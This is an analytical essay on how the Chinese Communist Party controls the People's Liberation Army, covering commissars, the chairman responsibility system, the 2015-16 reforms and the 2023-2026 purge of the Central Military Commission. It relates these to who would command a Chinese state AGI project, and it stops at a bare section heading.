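# Party control of the People's Liberation Army, military-civil fusion, and who would command a Chinese state AGI project

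## Objective and subjective control of an army, and the Chinese party-state in outline

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises China's army, navy, air, missile and information forces. It belongs to the Chinese Communist Party (the Party), not to the Chinese state. According to the Party's official histories, this arrangement dates from the summer of 1927, when the Party's alliance with the Nationalists collapsed and its leaders decided they needed soldiers of their own. Since 1932 the Party has claimed "absolute leadership" over its soldiers' politics, beliefs and organisation. Much later it added a policy called military-civil fusion, which aims to join civilian and military technology, industry, talent and infrastructure.

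Both arrangements bear on which person or body would command a Chinese state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The best available evidence is how the Party has dealt with its army, its earlier weapons programmes and private companies. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a unified Chinese AGI project exists, so statements about its command are inferences. The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official who promotes it may have something much more modest in mind.

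### Huntington's two kinds of control

Any state that keeps an army needs it to be strong enough to do its job and subordinate enough to take orders from civilians, a problem Feaver (1996) describes in *The Civil-military Problematique*. Civilians cannot simply force soldiers to obey, because the soldiers hold the weapons. Civilians who weaken the army to make themselves safe leave the country open to attack.

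Scholars still argue about the account of civilian control that the American political scientist Samuel Huntington gave in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Huntington argued that civilians are never one body with one interest, so trying to give them as much power over soldiers as possible in practice gives that power to a particular group. The group may be a king, a parliament, a president, or a social class such as the aristocracy. He called this subjective control. The group makes the army safe for itself by making it share the group's politics and interests. Rival civilian groups lose by this, which gives them good reason to seek their own allies among the officers.

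Under objective control, civilians recognise the officer corps as a profession and let it run its own sphere, and in return the officers keep out of politics. The profession has its own expertise (the "management of violence"), sense of responsibility to society and corporate identity. "The antithesis of objective control is military participation in politics," Huntington wrote, in a passage that Brooks quotes in her 2020 article *Paradoxes of Professionalism*; he wanted the army "politically sterile and neutral". Such a corps will serve in turn each civilian group that lawfully comes to power.

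Huntington preferred objective control because he expected professionalism to make an army both obedient and effective. Subjective control secures obedience but weakens the army, since civilians promote officers for their loyalties and shape the force to suit the ruling group. *Democracy at Arms*, a later Washington Examiner essay on the book, stresses Huntington's practical purpose, which was to enable the liberal United States to face the Soviet Union without giving up civilian control. He did not think his own country had solved the problem. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, Huntington (1956) had already argued that although the framers of the American Constitution cared a great deal about civil supremacy, the document had become an obstacle to it in the twentieth century.

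A weakness of Huntington's model is that it assumes people can tell a military matter from a political one. Brooks doubts they can, and her example is the 2009 American strategy review on Afghanistan, when General Stanley McChrystal pressed for more troops. Ten years later he explained that as a "technician" he had needed them for his operational objectives, while the war itself was the civilians' responsibility. Brooks argues that the norm of staying out of politics had taught a senior commander not to think about whether his plan could succeed politically. AI would be even harder to divide into military and political parts, because it has uses in weapons, policing, industry and propaganda.

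Democracies can also use subjective control. Kasurak (2022), in *Huntington in Canada*, finds that Canada's armed forces have argued for objective control since 1963, but that the country and its political leaders paid them little attention. He calls the outcome a triumph of subjective control in his subtitle. Canadian voters can replace the group in charge, which limits what that group can do with an army made to resemble society. Subjective control has very different consequences in countries where voters lack that power.

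### One order in two systems

Suppose that protests in a capital have overwhelmed the police and the leader wants troops on the streets.

Under objective control, the head of government decides whether to deploy the army, and the law determines whether she may. The defence minister passes the order to the senior general, who can advise on numbers and timing and warn that soldiers are poorly suited to police work. Politically, he need only establish whether the order comes from the lawful authority. If it does, he carries it out with units and methods of his own choosing. If the head of government loses office the following week, he takes orders from her successor. Most of the checks on the deployment come from outside the army. Legislators can refuse to extend it, judges can find it unlawful, and voters can punish it.

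Under subjective control, the leaders of the ruling group decide. Their order passes down a chain of group members, monitored by officials who are responsible for the troops' loyalty. In China these officials are called political commissars, and the next section explains how they work. The general has to establish whether the group's leaders want the order carried out. Legislators and judges also belong to the group, so an appeal to them leads back to the people who gave the order. The arrangement is strong while the leaders agree, but when they split, the general may receive conflicting orders from leaders who each have a claim on his loyalty, and he has no legal basis for choosing between them.

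Something like this happened in China in 1989, when the Party's General Secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed using martial law against student demonstrators in Beijing. Deng Xiaoping and the other Party elders overrode him, the government declared martial law, and in June the PLA cleared Tiananmen Square. The army as a whole obeyed, and this saved the Party's rule. But *Civil-Military Relations in China* (Kiselycznyk and Saunders, 2010), a review of two decades of scholarship, records that some units refused their orders. The Party responded with political campaigns inside the PLA, most of which faded within a few years.

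Such refusals are possible because an army can carry out an order only if thousands of people cooperate. An AGI that could do most intellectual work could presumably take over much of an army's planning, intelligence analysis and staff work, so a leader who commanded it would need the consent of fewer officers. It would also reproduce Feaver's problem, because a system powerful enough to protect its owners could also be used against them. Command of an AGI project is therefore a civil-military question even if the project employs no soldiers. This argument is based on the definition of AGI, and no government has yet put it to the test.

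### The Party's bodies and the state's

China has parallel Party and state hierarchies, and the same senior people often hold posts in both. When a person's Party and state ranks differ, the Party rank takes precedence.

| Body | Hierarchy | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee | Party | About 200 full members, whom a Party congress elects every five years; it formally elects the bodies above it |
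| Politburo | Party | About two dozen leaders who settle major policy |
| Standing Committee | Party | The inner group of seven that heads the Politburo |
| Central Military Commission (CMC) | Party, with a state twin | Commands the PLA |
| State Council | State | The government under the premier, with the ministries |
| National People's Congress | State | The legislature, which formally elects the state's leaders |
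| PLA | Party | The armed forces, under the CMC |

Kiselycznyk and Saunders write that senior leaders emerge from informal bargaining, although authority formally flows upward through elections. The soldiers who sit in the Central Committee and the party congresses, they write, ratify choices that others have made. The military share of the Central Committee fell from 23 percent at the 1992 congress to 20.5 percent at the 2007 congress. No officer has sat on the Standing Committee since 1997.

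The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands the army. It is formally two commissions, one of the Party and one of the state, with identical members, so the state can be said to command the army under the constitution, although the Party does so in fact. Unlike in Western governments, the army does not come under the cabinet. China's cabinet, the State Council, includes a ministry of defence, but the line of command does not run through it.

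Some scholars once expected the state's role in this double structure to grow. David Shambaugh and Andrew Scobell, two American specialists on the PLA, pointed to the National Defence Law of 1997, which widened the formal role of state bodies over the armed forces. Shambaugh wondered whether control of the army might come to work like economic policy, where the Party sets the broad direction and the state manages the rest. In 2010 Kiselycznyk and Saunders judged that any such shift was at an early stage, and noted that the army's newspaper kept publishing attacks on the idea of a national army. Political campaigns in the PLA regularly attack that idea, which suggests that Party leaders see it as a danger.

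### Does "subjective control" describe China?

Subjective control describes what the Party wants from the PLA. The PLA's regulations on political work describe an army that the Party founded and leads, and its members pledge loyalty to the Party, socialism, the motherland and the people, in that order. *Party-Army Relations in China* (Gilroy, Saunders and Wuthnow, 2021), a report on a seminar of specialists, concludes that the Party aspires to full subjective control, but that no single model explains the whole relationship.

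The Party aspires to subjective control of the PLA, but it is hard to tell how far it has succeeded. Its leaders can get every general to repeat a new slogan within days, but what the generals believe is much harder to know. In the two decades after 1989, officers also spent less of their time on political education and more on training. The most awkward fact for Huntington's scheme is that the PLA got better at its job, because he expected subjective control to damage an army. The Soviet case gave him some support. RAND (1966) described a Red Army in which commanders took criticism from Party functionaries and their own subordinates, were never sure of their standing, and suffered in morale and efficiency. Soviet leaders knowingly accepted this harm, but the PLA seems to have suffered less. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly doubts the older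 literature's claim that politics consumed the PLA's attention, since an army so distracted could hardly have modernised steadily.

One solution is to treat Huntington's types as stages. Herspring's *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations* (1999) compares political officers and line officers in the Soviet Union and East Germany. He found that subjective control fitted the Soviet Union of the early 1920s. As Soviet officers absorbed the regime's values, the relationship became symbiotic, and the methods of control came to look more like objective ones. East German line officers and political officers had never been as hostile to each other as Huntington supposed. Herspring is right that a ruling party need not watch people so closely if they already agree with it. But his evidence applies only partly to China, because the Bolsheviks had to use the Tsar's officers and had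 good reason to distrust them, whereas the Chinese Party raised its own army and fought alongside it for more than twenty years.

Perlmutter and LeoGrande (1982), in *The Party in Uniform*, treat that shared war as central. Almost every important officer in a communist state is also a party member, and at the top the same people hold senior posts in both the party and the army. They argue that this "dual-role elite" works for the party inside the army and for the army inside the party, so it makes no sense to ask which one it serves. Communist states therefore lack two things the Western debate assumes, a clear line between civilian and military leaders and a belief that the army should be apolitical. Disputes that would elsewhere set the generals against the cabinet go up to the party's leaders, who settle them and send their decisions back down.

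Perlmutter and LeoGrande sorted communist states by how much autonomy the army had. They described the army and party as "fused" in Cuba, where the guerrilla army had governed before a working communist party existed. In China the relationship was "symbiotic", with leaders moving between military and civilian posts. In the Soviet Union it had become a "coalition", because the army's weapons required knowledge that civilian politicians lacked. They expected symbiotic relationships to move towards coalition as armies grew more technical.

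They were largely right about this in China. The revolutionary generation, who had been both commanders and politicians, retired and died. By 2010, according to Kiselycznyk and Saunders, civilian leaders were rising through the provinces and ministries with no substantial military experience, officers were rising through military schools and often a single region, and the two groups seldom met before they reached the top. So the dual elite on which the theory rests has mostly gone. Perlmutter and LeoGrande's distinction between ordinary times and crises has lasted better. In ordinary times, the army bargains for its interests like any other bureaucracy, while in crises, rival party factions try to recruit it. They also observed that no communist army had ever overthrown its party in a coup. They thought officers might move against particular leaders, but not against the party as such. This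 suggests that a contest over who commands a powerful new technology in China would probably take place inside the Party.

### The bargain, and the case for objective control

Ellis Joffe, an Israeli scholar of the PLA, and the American analyst James Mulvenon argued that the army went on obeying after the civilian and military elites separated, but on conditions. In their model of "conditional compliance", the civilians get the army's loyalty, above all if someone challenges the Party's rule. In return, the PLA gets autonomy in purely military affairs, money for modernisation, and a voice on a few other matters such as Taiwan, arms sales and relations with the United States. Mulvenon thought the soldiers should have had more bargaining power than the new civilian leaders, who lacked the standing of Mao or Deng and relied on the army as their last line of defence. But the officers' professionalism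 and their reluctance to be dragged into politics again held them back.

The best evidence for the bargain is the 1998 order that made the PLA give up most of its businesses, which had grown into a commercial empire and turned many officers into part-time traders. The order caused real friction, and the civilians appear to have bought the army's compliance with a large increase in the military budget. But the episode also counts against the model's stronger claim, because analysts who credited the army with great leverage had expected the withdrawal to be slower, angrier and less complete than it was.

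Budgets are limited evidence of whether a government is buying its army's loyalty. China's official defence budget rose by double digits in real terms every year from 1997 to about 2010, and the Party may have been buying loyalty. But Kiselycznyk and Saunders point out that the budget stayed roughly level as a share of the economy and of central government spending. They argue that if spending reflected a bargain between generals and politicians, it would have risen and fallen with their relative strength, which it did not. A government that only wanted a modern army would have spent much the same way.

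They also tested the rival models on four episodes and found that none had much predictive power. The worst failure concerned Jiang Zemin, whom Deng chose as leader in 1989. Most analysts doubted that a civilian with no military ties could survive, and many saw the PLA as kingmaker. But Jiang consolidated his power, and the army played only a small role in the succession. Conditional compliance is still useful for describing what each side wanted from the other in the 1990s and 2000s. Mulvenon allowed that the bargain might be temporary. The section on the purge of the CMC discusses whether it has since broken down.

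Nan Li, who has studied the PLA at the US Naval War College, goes further and argues that control in China has moved towards Huntington's objective type. In *Chinese Civil-Military Relations in the Post-Deng Era* (2010), he sets out to dispute the common assumption that, because the PLA is a party army, its main business must be domestic politics. In *Civil-Military Relations in Post-Deng China* (2021), he tests that assumption against what commissars do, how far the army joins in leadership struggles, and how often people move between civilian and military careers. He describes the result as "quasi-institutionalization", meaning that clear boundaries have developed between the Party and the PLA and that the army has more room to perfect its own skills.

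Li's explanation centers on the insecurity of leaders who had never commanded troops. Jiang and his successors could not rely on old comradeship, so they reduced their dependence on the army by governing well enough, and delivering enough growth, that they would rarely need it at home. A stronger People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force for internal security, also reduced that need. The leaders encouraged the PLA to concentrate on foreign threats. In Li's view, even the purpose of political work changed, from checking officers' loyalty to building cohesion and helping units prepare to fight.

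This explains the rise in competence that subjective control does not, and it fits the twenty years after 1989 well. It fits the years under Xi Jinping, the Party's leader since 2012, less well. Just before the Party congress of October 2017, NBR, an American institute for Asian research, published a brief saying that Chinese politics had "more rules than ever". Five months later the National People's Congress abolished the two-term limit on the state presidency. Gilroy and colleagues list renewed political education, an anti-corruption campaign and institutional changes under Xi, all of which tightened the Party's hold on the army. If one leader can move the boundaries that far, they were perhaps more his predecessors' policy than a settled institution.

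### A borrowed label

A deeper problem with calling China a case of objective control, as much recent scholarship does, is that writers on China have mostly adopted Huntington's term without his causal theory. In that theory, a society's dominant ideology determines how much power officers can hold while remaining professional, and professionalism makes them obedient. Where the ideology is hostile to military values, as he thought liberalism, fascism and Marxism all were, officers can remain professional only if they give up power and live apart from society. Where it is friendly to those values, as he thought conservatism was, they can hold considerable political power and still remain professional.

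Since the 1980s, China's official ideology has become much friendlier to soldiers and the PLA has become far more professional, but officers have lost political power. The ideology moved from class struggle towards nationalism, while the PLA brought back ranks in 1988, rebuilt its academies and later gave up most of its businesses. On Huntington's reasoning, officers had no need to lose political power under these conditions. Yet their share of the Central Committee fell from about 45 percent in 1969, when the army was holding the country together during the Cultural Revolution, to around a fifth or less from the late 1980s onward. This does not quite refute Huntington, since he said only that soldiers in a friendly society *may* hold more power, and it is disputable whether Maoism was ever hostile to military values. But a theory explains little if its central variable moved the wrong way,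 and without the theory "objective control" means little more than that the PLA is competent and obedient. Huntington's definition also requires political neutrality, which the Party forbids.

The American political scientist M. Taylor Fravel calls this condition "subjective objective control", meaning that a professional army remains political and loyal to a party. He attributes changes in it to how united the Party's leaders are. When they agree on policy and on who holds power, none of them gains by drawing generals into their disputes, and the army can concentrate on military work. If the leaders are divided, each faction looks for allies in the military, as happened in the Cultural Revolution. Party unity explains the shrinking military presence in Party bodies better than ideology does, and this explanation is consistent with what Perlmutter and LeoGrande observed in crises.

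Party control of the PLA also depends heavily on a few people. Gilroy and colleagues judged in 2021 that civilian control of the PLA was institutionally weak and depended largely on Xi himself. They identified the succession to Xi as the critical variable, and a major war or domestic unrest as the other severe tests. Xi took a third term as General Secretary in 2022 and designated no successor.

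## Commissars, party committees and the chairman of the Central Military Commission

The Party's dependence on one man is the newest part of a much older system for controlling the army. By the Party's own account, the system dates from September 1927, when Mao Zedong stopped at Sanwan, a village in Jiangxi province, with fewer than a thousand soldiers left from a failed uprising. Soldiers were deserting, and the Party had little organisation among the ordinary troops. Mao put a party branch in every company and party committees in the larger units, and had the committees decide important questions.

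In December 1929, party delegates from the Fourth Red Army met at Gutian in Fujian province and adopted a resolution by Mao. It opposed the "purely military viewpoint" of officers who thought the army existed only to fight. The meeting confirmed that the army was subordinate to the Party. Xi held a conference on political work at the same site in 2014, where he told his officers that the PLA's most fundamental political problems were ideological (Saunders and Wuthnow 2019, *Large and In Charge*).

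### Inside a unit

A commander and a political commissar jointly head every major PLA unit. They hold the same grade, and the commissar can co-sign orders, as Li explains in *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army*. The commander deals mainly with training and fighting, while the commissar is responsible for the unit's loyalty, discipline and morale. In smaller units, political instructors do a similar job to the commissar's.

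Each unit's party standing committee, made up of the commander, the commissar and their deputies, discusses and votes on major military and political decisions. The commander and commissar are then both responsible for carrying them out. The commissar normally chairs the committee, which gives him some advantage over the commander, who is formally his equal.

A political work department supports the commissar and handles party organisation, personnel, political education, public relations and political warfare. Personnel work gives the department much of its influence, because its staff keep officers' files and help decide who gets promoted. A commander who wants promotion therefore has good reason to stay on good terms with his commissar.

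Suppose a brigade receives an order to prepare one of its battalions for a landing exercise. The steps it would take follow the general rules that Li describes.

1. The order comes from the group army, the formation above the brigade. The commander's staff draft a training plan, while the political work department goes through the files and suggests which officers should lead the battalion.
2. The commissar calls a meeting of the standing committee. The commander presents the plan, a deputy objects that nobody has tried the new vehicles at sea, and the members vote. The commander has one vote.
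3. The commander and the commissar both sign the resulting order. The commander runs the training, the commissar looks after morale and discipline, and both are responsible if the exercise goes badly.
4. If real fighting breaks out during the exercise, the commander can move his troops at once without consulting the committee. This exception covers crises as well as war.
5. Afterwards the commander reports to his superior at the group army, and the commissar reports to the commissar and political staff there. Neither reports to the provincial party secretary or to any other civilian.

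Suppose two vehicles sank because someone in the brigade had taken a bribe and bought cheap seals. The commissar ought to report this, but he signed the order too, and his promotion depends on the brigade's record. Li argues that commissars in this position tend to cooperate with their commanders, report good results and cover up serious failures.

Discipline inspection, the Party's internal system for investigating corruption and disloyalty, is supposed to catch what the commissar leaves out. But until Xi's reforms, the inspectors belonged to the political work department, so they worked for the leaders they were meant to inspect. Xi complained about the results in a speech quoted in Lim's *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, a study of party control since 2012. He said that inspection teams from above or tips from ordinary members had exposed most of the corrupt officers, while the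 party committees working alongside those officers had found almost nothing and had sometimes hidden what they knew.

### The reform of 2015 and 2016

Xi responded by taking inspection away from the units and running it from the top, as part of the largest reorganisation of the PLA since the 1950s. Four general departments had stood between the CMC and the troops. They had become strong enough to limit the CMC's command of the troops, and they controlled much of the information that reached it. Xi's predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, had both wanted deeper changes than the bureaucracy would let them make.

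| Function | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work for the CMC | Four general departments, for staff, political work, logistics and armaments | 15 departments, commissions and offices that report directly to the CMC |
| Command of operations | Seven military regions, which the ground forces dominated | Five theatre commands that combine the services |
| Building and running the forces in peacetime | Largely the same commanders who led operations | The headquarters of the services |
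| Discipline inspection | General Political Department, from 1990 | CMC Discipline Inspection Commission |
| Auditing | General Logistics Department, from 1992 to 2014 | CMC Audit Office |
| Military courts and prosecutors | General Political Department | CMC Political and Legal Affairs Commission |

In testimony to a US congressional commission, Mulvenon (2022) quotes Xi praising the new division of labour, with the CMC "in charge of the overall affairs" and the theatre commands "in charge of warfare". Li stresses that a regional commander used to prepare troops in peacetime and lead them in war, which made him something like a lord on his own estate. Since the reform, one set of generals has built the forces and another has commanded them, and only the CMC has authority over both.

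According to PLA figures that Saunders and Wuthnow report, military auditors examined 4,024 officers of regiment-leader grade or above between 2013 and 2015. The audits recovered 12.1 billion yuan (about $1.9 billion) and led to hundreds of lesser penalties and 21 dismissals, about one for every 190 officers examined. Given the later scandals, the auditors probably missed a good deal of corruption or treated much of it leniently, though the low dismissal rate could also mean that serious corruption was rare.

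In October 2017 Xi also cut the CMC from eleven members to seven, and the service commanders lost the seats that had come with their jobs. Lim takes this as evidence that Xi was reversing the CMC's development into an ordinary committee, where members divide the work and the chairman has to listen to them all. The smaller size is weak evidence for this. Mulvenon points out that the constitution doesn't fix the number of members or the posts they must hold, and that the eleven-member commission was the exception among those since 1989. The removal of the service commanders supports Lim better, since they had an independent base and their own sources of information. The purges since 2023, which the next section describes, have emptied most of the remaining seats.

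The CMC's General Office controls the flow of papers to the chairman and his colleagues. Xi placed Zhong Shaojun there, a civilian aide who had worked for him when Xi ran Zhejiang province. Zhong received the rank of senior colonel and became the office's director in 2018. The body that carried out the military reform was also part of the General Office, so Xi could follow the reform without relying on the departments he was breaking up.

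### The chairman responsibility system

The rule that gives the chairman the final say predates Xi's chairmanship. The 1982 state constitution, which created the state's version of the CMC, gave the chairman overall responsibility for its work. In practice, the two chairmen before Xi left much of that work to the generals. In Lim's account, a chairman without military experience comes to rely on a few senior officers who actually run the PLA.

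Promotions show how much power those officers had under Hu. The political scientist Daniel Mattingly found that officers who had once served in the same unit as Guo Boxiong, one of the CMC's two vice-chairmen, were over 25 percentage points more likely than their peers to become full generals. For those who had served with the other vice-chairman, Xu Caihou, the advantage was more than 50 points. Li, however, thinks that functional and professional grounds explain promotions in these years better than factional ones, and notes that the professionals on the CMC recommended most of the candidates. In both accounts, the chairman was not choosing most of the generals, but Mattingly's findings make the professionals' recommendations look less neutral than Li suggests.

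In late 2014 the military press began to write about the "CMC chairman responsibility system". Mulvenon notes in *The Yuan Stops Here* that it contrasted this with an earlier "vice-chairman responsibility system", a fairly open criticism of the Hu years. The Party wrote the chairman's responsibility into its own constitution at its October 2017 congress, and Mulvenon found a "dramatic new emphasis" on it there in *The Cult of Xi and the Rise of the CMC Chairman Responsibility System*. Day to day, according to Li, all major PLA organisations must report to the chairman on every important matter, and he must decide every important issue.

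Party doctrine requires collective leadership in military units, so a brigade commander has to put a major decision to a vote, but at the top of the army the chairman of the Central Military Commission decides alone. Officially, these rules do not conflict, because an officer obeys the Party by obeying the chairman. Sinocism's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, a newsletter analysis of Party and military documents, finds that Party texts under Xi call the chairman responsibility system the "fundamental mechanism for realizing" the Party's absolute leadership of the army.

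Apart from the chairman, the Party's civilian leaders have very little access to the army. The chairman is normally the only civilian on the CMC, and no other civilian member of the Politburo has authority over the PLA. Scobell (2017) explains in *Civil-Military "Rules of the Game" on the Eve of China's 19th Party Congress* that orders come from the CMC and never from the Politburo. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, Premier Wen Jiabao, then one of the most senior people in the Party, tried to bring the government's and the army's relief headquarters together. Guo Boxiong reportedly resisted because he did not consider the premier part of his chain of command.

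Xi has cut some of the links between civilian officials and the PLA. Before 2016, regional party secretaries often served as "first commissars" of the army's reserve units and led their committee meetings. The reform moved those units under the CMC and the theatre commands and ended the secretaries' role. Until 2015, Xi also took civilian Politburo members on visits to troops, but on later visits his whole delegation wore uniform. He created one new link, a National Security Commission where civilian and military officials meet. Saunders and Wuthnow mention anecdotal reports that the commission passes on information from one of the PLA's operations centres, but the PLA still decides what information to hand over.

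Scholars disagree about how these changes have affected Party control. Kou (2017), in *Xi Jinping in Command*, lists the emphasis on the chairman, the new bodies under the top leader and the command reform as parts of a single trend. Lim disputes the view that Xi has been building institutions that strengthen the Party's hold, and cites Kou as an example of it. In Lim's view, the slogan changed no institution, and Xi has made control of the army personal at the Party's expense. Li views the reforms more favourably because they gave the civilian commander-in-chief more power over his generals.

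Li and Lim are partly measuring different things. The chairman gained power over the generals, but the Central Committee and the Politburo gained none over him or them, and the PLA has heard for a decade that the chairman's decision is final. If he and the other leaders disagreed about how to use the army, or about a weapon it controlled, the system would favour him, though he would still need generals who carried out his orders and told him the truth.

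### Officers who watch officers

Lim analyses this problem with principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study what happens when a principal hires an agent who knows more about the job. The Party's leaders are the principal and the PLA is the agent. The leaders have to choose how much authority to delegate and then check how the army uses it, which is hard because soldiers know far more about tactics and logistics than civilians do. An army's performance is also unusually hard to measure in peacetime, since no exercise reliably imitates combat against a determined enemy. The theory must be applied carefully to armies, because an agent in an economic model may want to do no work at all, while soldiers generally want to defend the country but may disagree with civilians about how to do it and what it should cost.

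Principals can limit an agent's powers, choose agents who share their aims, or appoint someone to watch them. Each method has a drawback. Few people are qualified to be generals, so leaders cannot be very selective. A watcher who can veto military decisions may slow the army down or befriend the officers he watches.

The theory points to two old faults in the Party's control of the PLA. The Party delegated too much to the PLA, which wrote its own strategy, ran businesses, and stood ready to put down unrest. It also oversaw the PLA too little. Lim finds that Xi has worked hard to reduce excessive delegation by telling the PLA that it exists to fight wars, but has done much less about weak oversight. The PLA selects commissars from its own ranks, trains them in its own academies, and sets their pay and grades, so they are less independent as monitors than they appear. The new discipline inspectors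 have a separate chain of command, but they are also soldiers.

Few outsiders monitor the PLA. Journalists can sometimes expose misconduct in the civilian government, but the Party never gives them the same access to the army. Military prosecutors handle the PLA's corruption cases in secret. Wuthnow and Saunders (2024), in *More Red but Still Expert*, call the PLA "fundamentally a self-policing organization with almost no genuine civilian party oversight". Civilian auditors and inspectors would be an obvious remedy, but Wuthnow suggests in *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?* that Xi avoided using them because it would have caused too much resentment among senior officers or been too difficult.

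The record on corruption supports this criticism. Li observes that investigators have caught as many political officers as military, logistics or armament officers, and in 2024 the head of the CMC's Political Work Department came under investigation. Saunders and Wuthnow explain that commissars, committee members and inspectors could check one another only if they put the Party ahead of their own interests. When they stopped doing so, all the checks failed together, and some of the monitors joined in selling promotions.

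Two weapons tests suggest that the chairman can also lack information about new technology. In January 2007 the PLA destroyed a satellite with a missile, and Hu and his civilian officials seemed unprepared for the foreign reaction. In January 2011 it flew its J-20 stealth fighter while the US defence secretary was visiting Beijing. Saunders and Wuthnow think the most convincing explanation is that nobody had told Hu the operational details and timing of either test. Hu's government supported both programmes, so this was not mutiny. Xi has more channels of information than Hu had, but they all run through the PLA. If the PLA managed an AGI project, the chairman would presumably learn about its progress and failures from officers whose careers depended on the project.

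Xi has tried to make collusion harder by moving officers around. When he set up the five theatre commands, four of the first commanders came from other regions, while all five commissars were local. In the theatres' ground forces, one level down, the pattern was reversed. Commanders and their commissars therefore seldom knew each other beforehand, and a theatre commander who wanted to use troops without permission would also have had to work through subordinates he did not know. But the rotation missed an important group. Wuthnow found that about 40 percent of the three- and four-star generals in the CMC's departments in 2021 had not worked outside Beijing for a decade. Two of those departments, for equipment and for political work, were at the centre of later scandals.

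I think this evidence shows only that commissars are bad at exposing corruption they may be part of, not that Party control inside the PLA is weak. Troops who leave their barracks without orders are much harder to hide than a bribe, and a commissar gains nothing by concealing a mutiny that is bound to fail. The system may therefore guard quite well against open disobedience but produce poor reports on money, equipment and competence.

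Ledberg (2018), in *Analysing Chinese Civil–Military Relations*, gives another reason to avoid a single verdict. Most studies of the subject look at the top of the army, but Ledberg studied it from below, interviewing serving personnel and examining how officers organised their work at two of China's leading military academies. She found that officers' professional freedom and the Party's direct control varied by issue and by level of the hierarchy. This fits with Lim's finding that outsiders have little say, because an army can be free of civilian supervision and still control some of its own members closely. Combat units such as brigades might show a different pattern from academies.

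### Does dual command slow the army down?

Shared command looks slow because a committee has to meet and two people have to sign. RAND's study of the Red Army found that political supervision hurt efficiency, but there is little direct evidence on the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a wide split among specialists. Those at one end think the PLA cannot conduct modern operations because of its organisation and culture, or because of its duty to protect the Party's rule.

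Some of Xi's changes suggest that he also sees a drawback. The political work system lost discipline inspection and some of its personnel functions, and the share of political officers among the Central Committee's military members fell sharply in 2017. Lim says only that this may help if the old structures did slow commanders down. PLA writers still argue about how much the committees should decide in operations, and some foreign researchers have seen renewed emphasis on the committees' role in command. Rotating officers probably had a drawback too, since it gave theatre commanders a commissar and subordinates they did not know.

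Defenders of the system can reply that committee decisions take longer but may be carried out faster. Once the committee has voted, neither the commander nor the commissar can easily disown the order, and the political staff can explain it to the troops. In principle, the commander can also act alone in a crisis, which avoids delay when it would do the most harm.

The military reform itself is the best evidence for this reply. Xi's two predecessors had failed to overcome the bureaucracy's resistance. Xi announced a cut of 300,000 troops in September 2015 and had abolished the four general departments by the following January. The CMC's inspection teams were assigned to check whether units were following the reform directives, so officers who delayed also risked a financial investigation.

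But Xi also made compliance attractive. No high-ranking officer lost his job because of the mergers, and those who stayed in the PLA reportedly received a 40 percent pay rise. It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from the inspectors rather than the inducements. A peacetime reorganisation also does not show how a brigade would behave under fire, when its plan has failed and someone has to tell headquarters. The PLA may handle that situation badly. The German foreign-policy institute SWP's study *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* concludes that the army's opaque structures and decision-making encourage groupthink.

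## The purge of the Central Military Commission, 2023 to 2026

The CMC's members were among the officers responsible for reporting failures to Xi, and between 2023 and 2026 he removed almost all of them. By early November 2026 only two of its seven seats were filled, one by Xi and the other by Zhang Shengmin, the general who had overseen the investigations into his colleagues. The other five had belonged to generals whom the Party named to the commission in 2022, when Xi had already led it for ten years.

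### From the Rocket Force to the vice-chairman

The purge began in July 2023, when Xi dismissed the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear and long-range ballistic missiles. It soon spread to the PLA's equipment buyers. Li Shangfu, who had headed the CMC's Equipment Development Department before becoming defence minister in 2023, vanished from public view that August. His predecessor, Wei Fenghe, had once commanded the Rocket Force, according to LB.ua's *Двох колишніх міністрів оборони Китаю засудили до смертної кари за корупцію* (2026). The Party expelled both men on 27 June 2024. In May 2026 a military court gave them suspended death sentences, which will become life imprisonment without parole after two years. Mediafax's *Doi foști miniștri ai Apărării din China au fost condamnați la moarte* reports that the court convicted Wei of taking bribes and Li of both taking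 and paying them.

Investigators next turned to promotions. Miao Hua, the director of the CMC's Political Work Department, had kept the political files on senior officers and recommended them for promotion until his suspension in November 2024. He Weidong, one of the CMC's two vice-chairmen, made his last public appearance in March 2025. On 17 October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Party had expelled both men and seven other officers. Later that month the Central Committee made Zhang Shengmin a CMC vice-chairman at its Fourth Plenum, a full meeting of its members.

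That left Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman and the PLA's most senior officer. He was the son of a revolutionary hero, a long-standing associate of Xi and one of the few Chinese generals who had fought in a war. On 24 January 2026 the ministry announced that he and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, were under investigation. The legislature removed both men from the state's version of the CMC on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Politburo expelled them from the Party on 21 September.

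The Central Committee confirmed that decision at its Fifth Plenum, which met from 26 to 29 October 2026. It confirmed 33 expulsions in all, according to The Standard's *China's Communist Party confirms expulsion of 33 officials*, and the list included civilians such as a former industry minister and a former chairman of the securities regulator. No plenum since 1978 had confirmed so many, according to HK01's *五中全會｜開除33名高層黨籍 含馬興瑞張又俠 改革開放後最多*. The 33 included Zhong Shaojun, Xi's former aide in the CMC's General Office. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) puts attendance at 162 full members and 117 alternates, or about 74 percent of those elected in 2022.

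The plenum also put Zhang Shengmin in the Politburo, making him its only soldier. Neil Thomas, a specialist on Chinese politics, says nobody had joined the Politburo between party congresses since 1994 (cited in Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*). But the Central Committee did not fill the CMC's five empty seats. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) still lists only Xi and Zhang Shengmin as members on 4 November. The next party congress is due in the second half of 2027.

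### Charges, inferences and rumours

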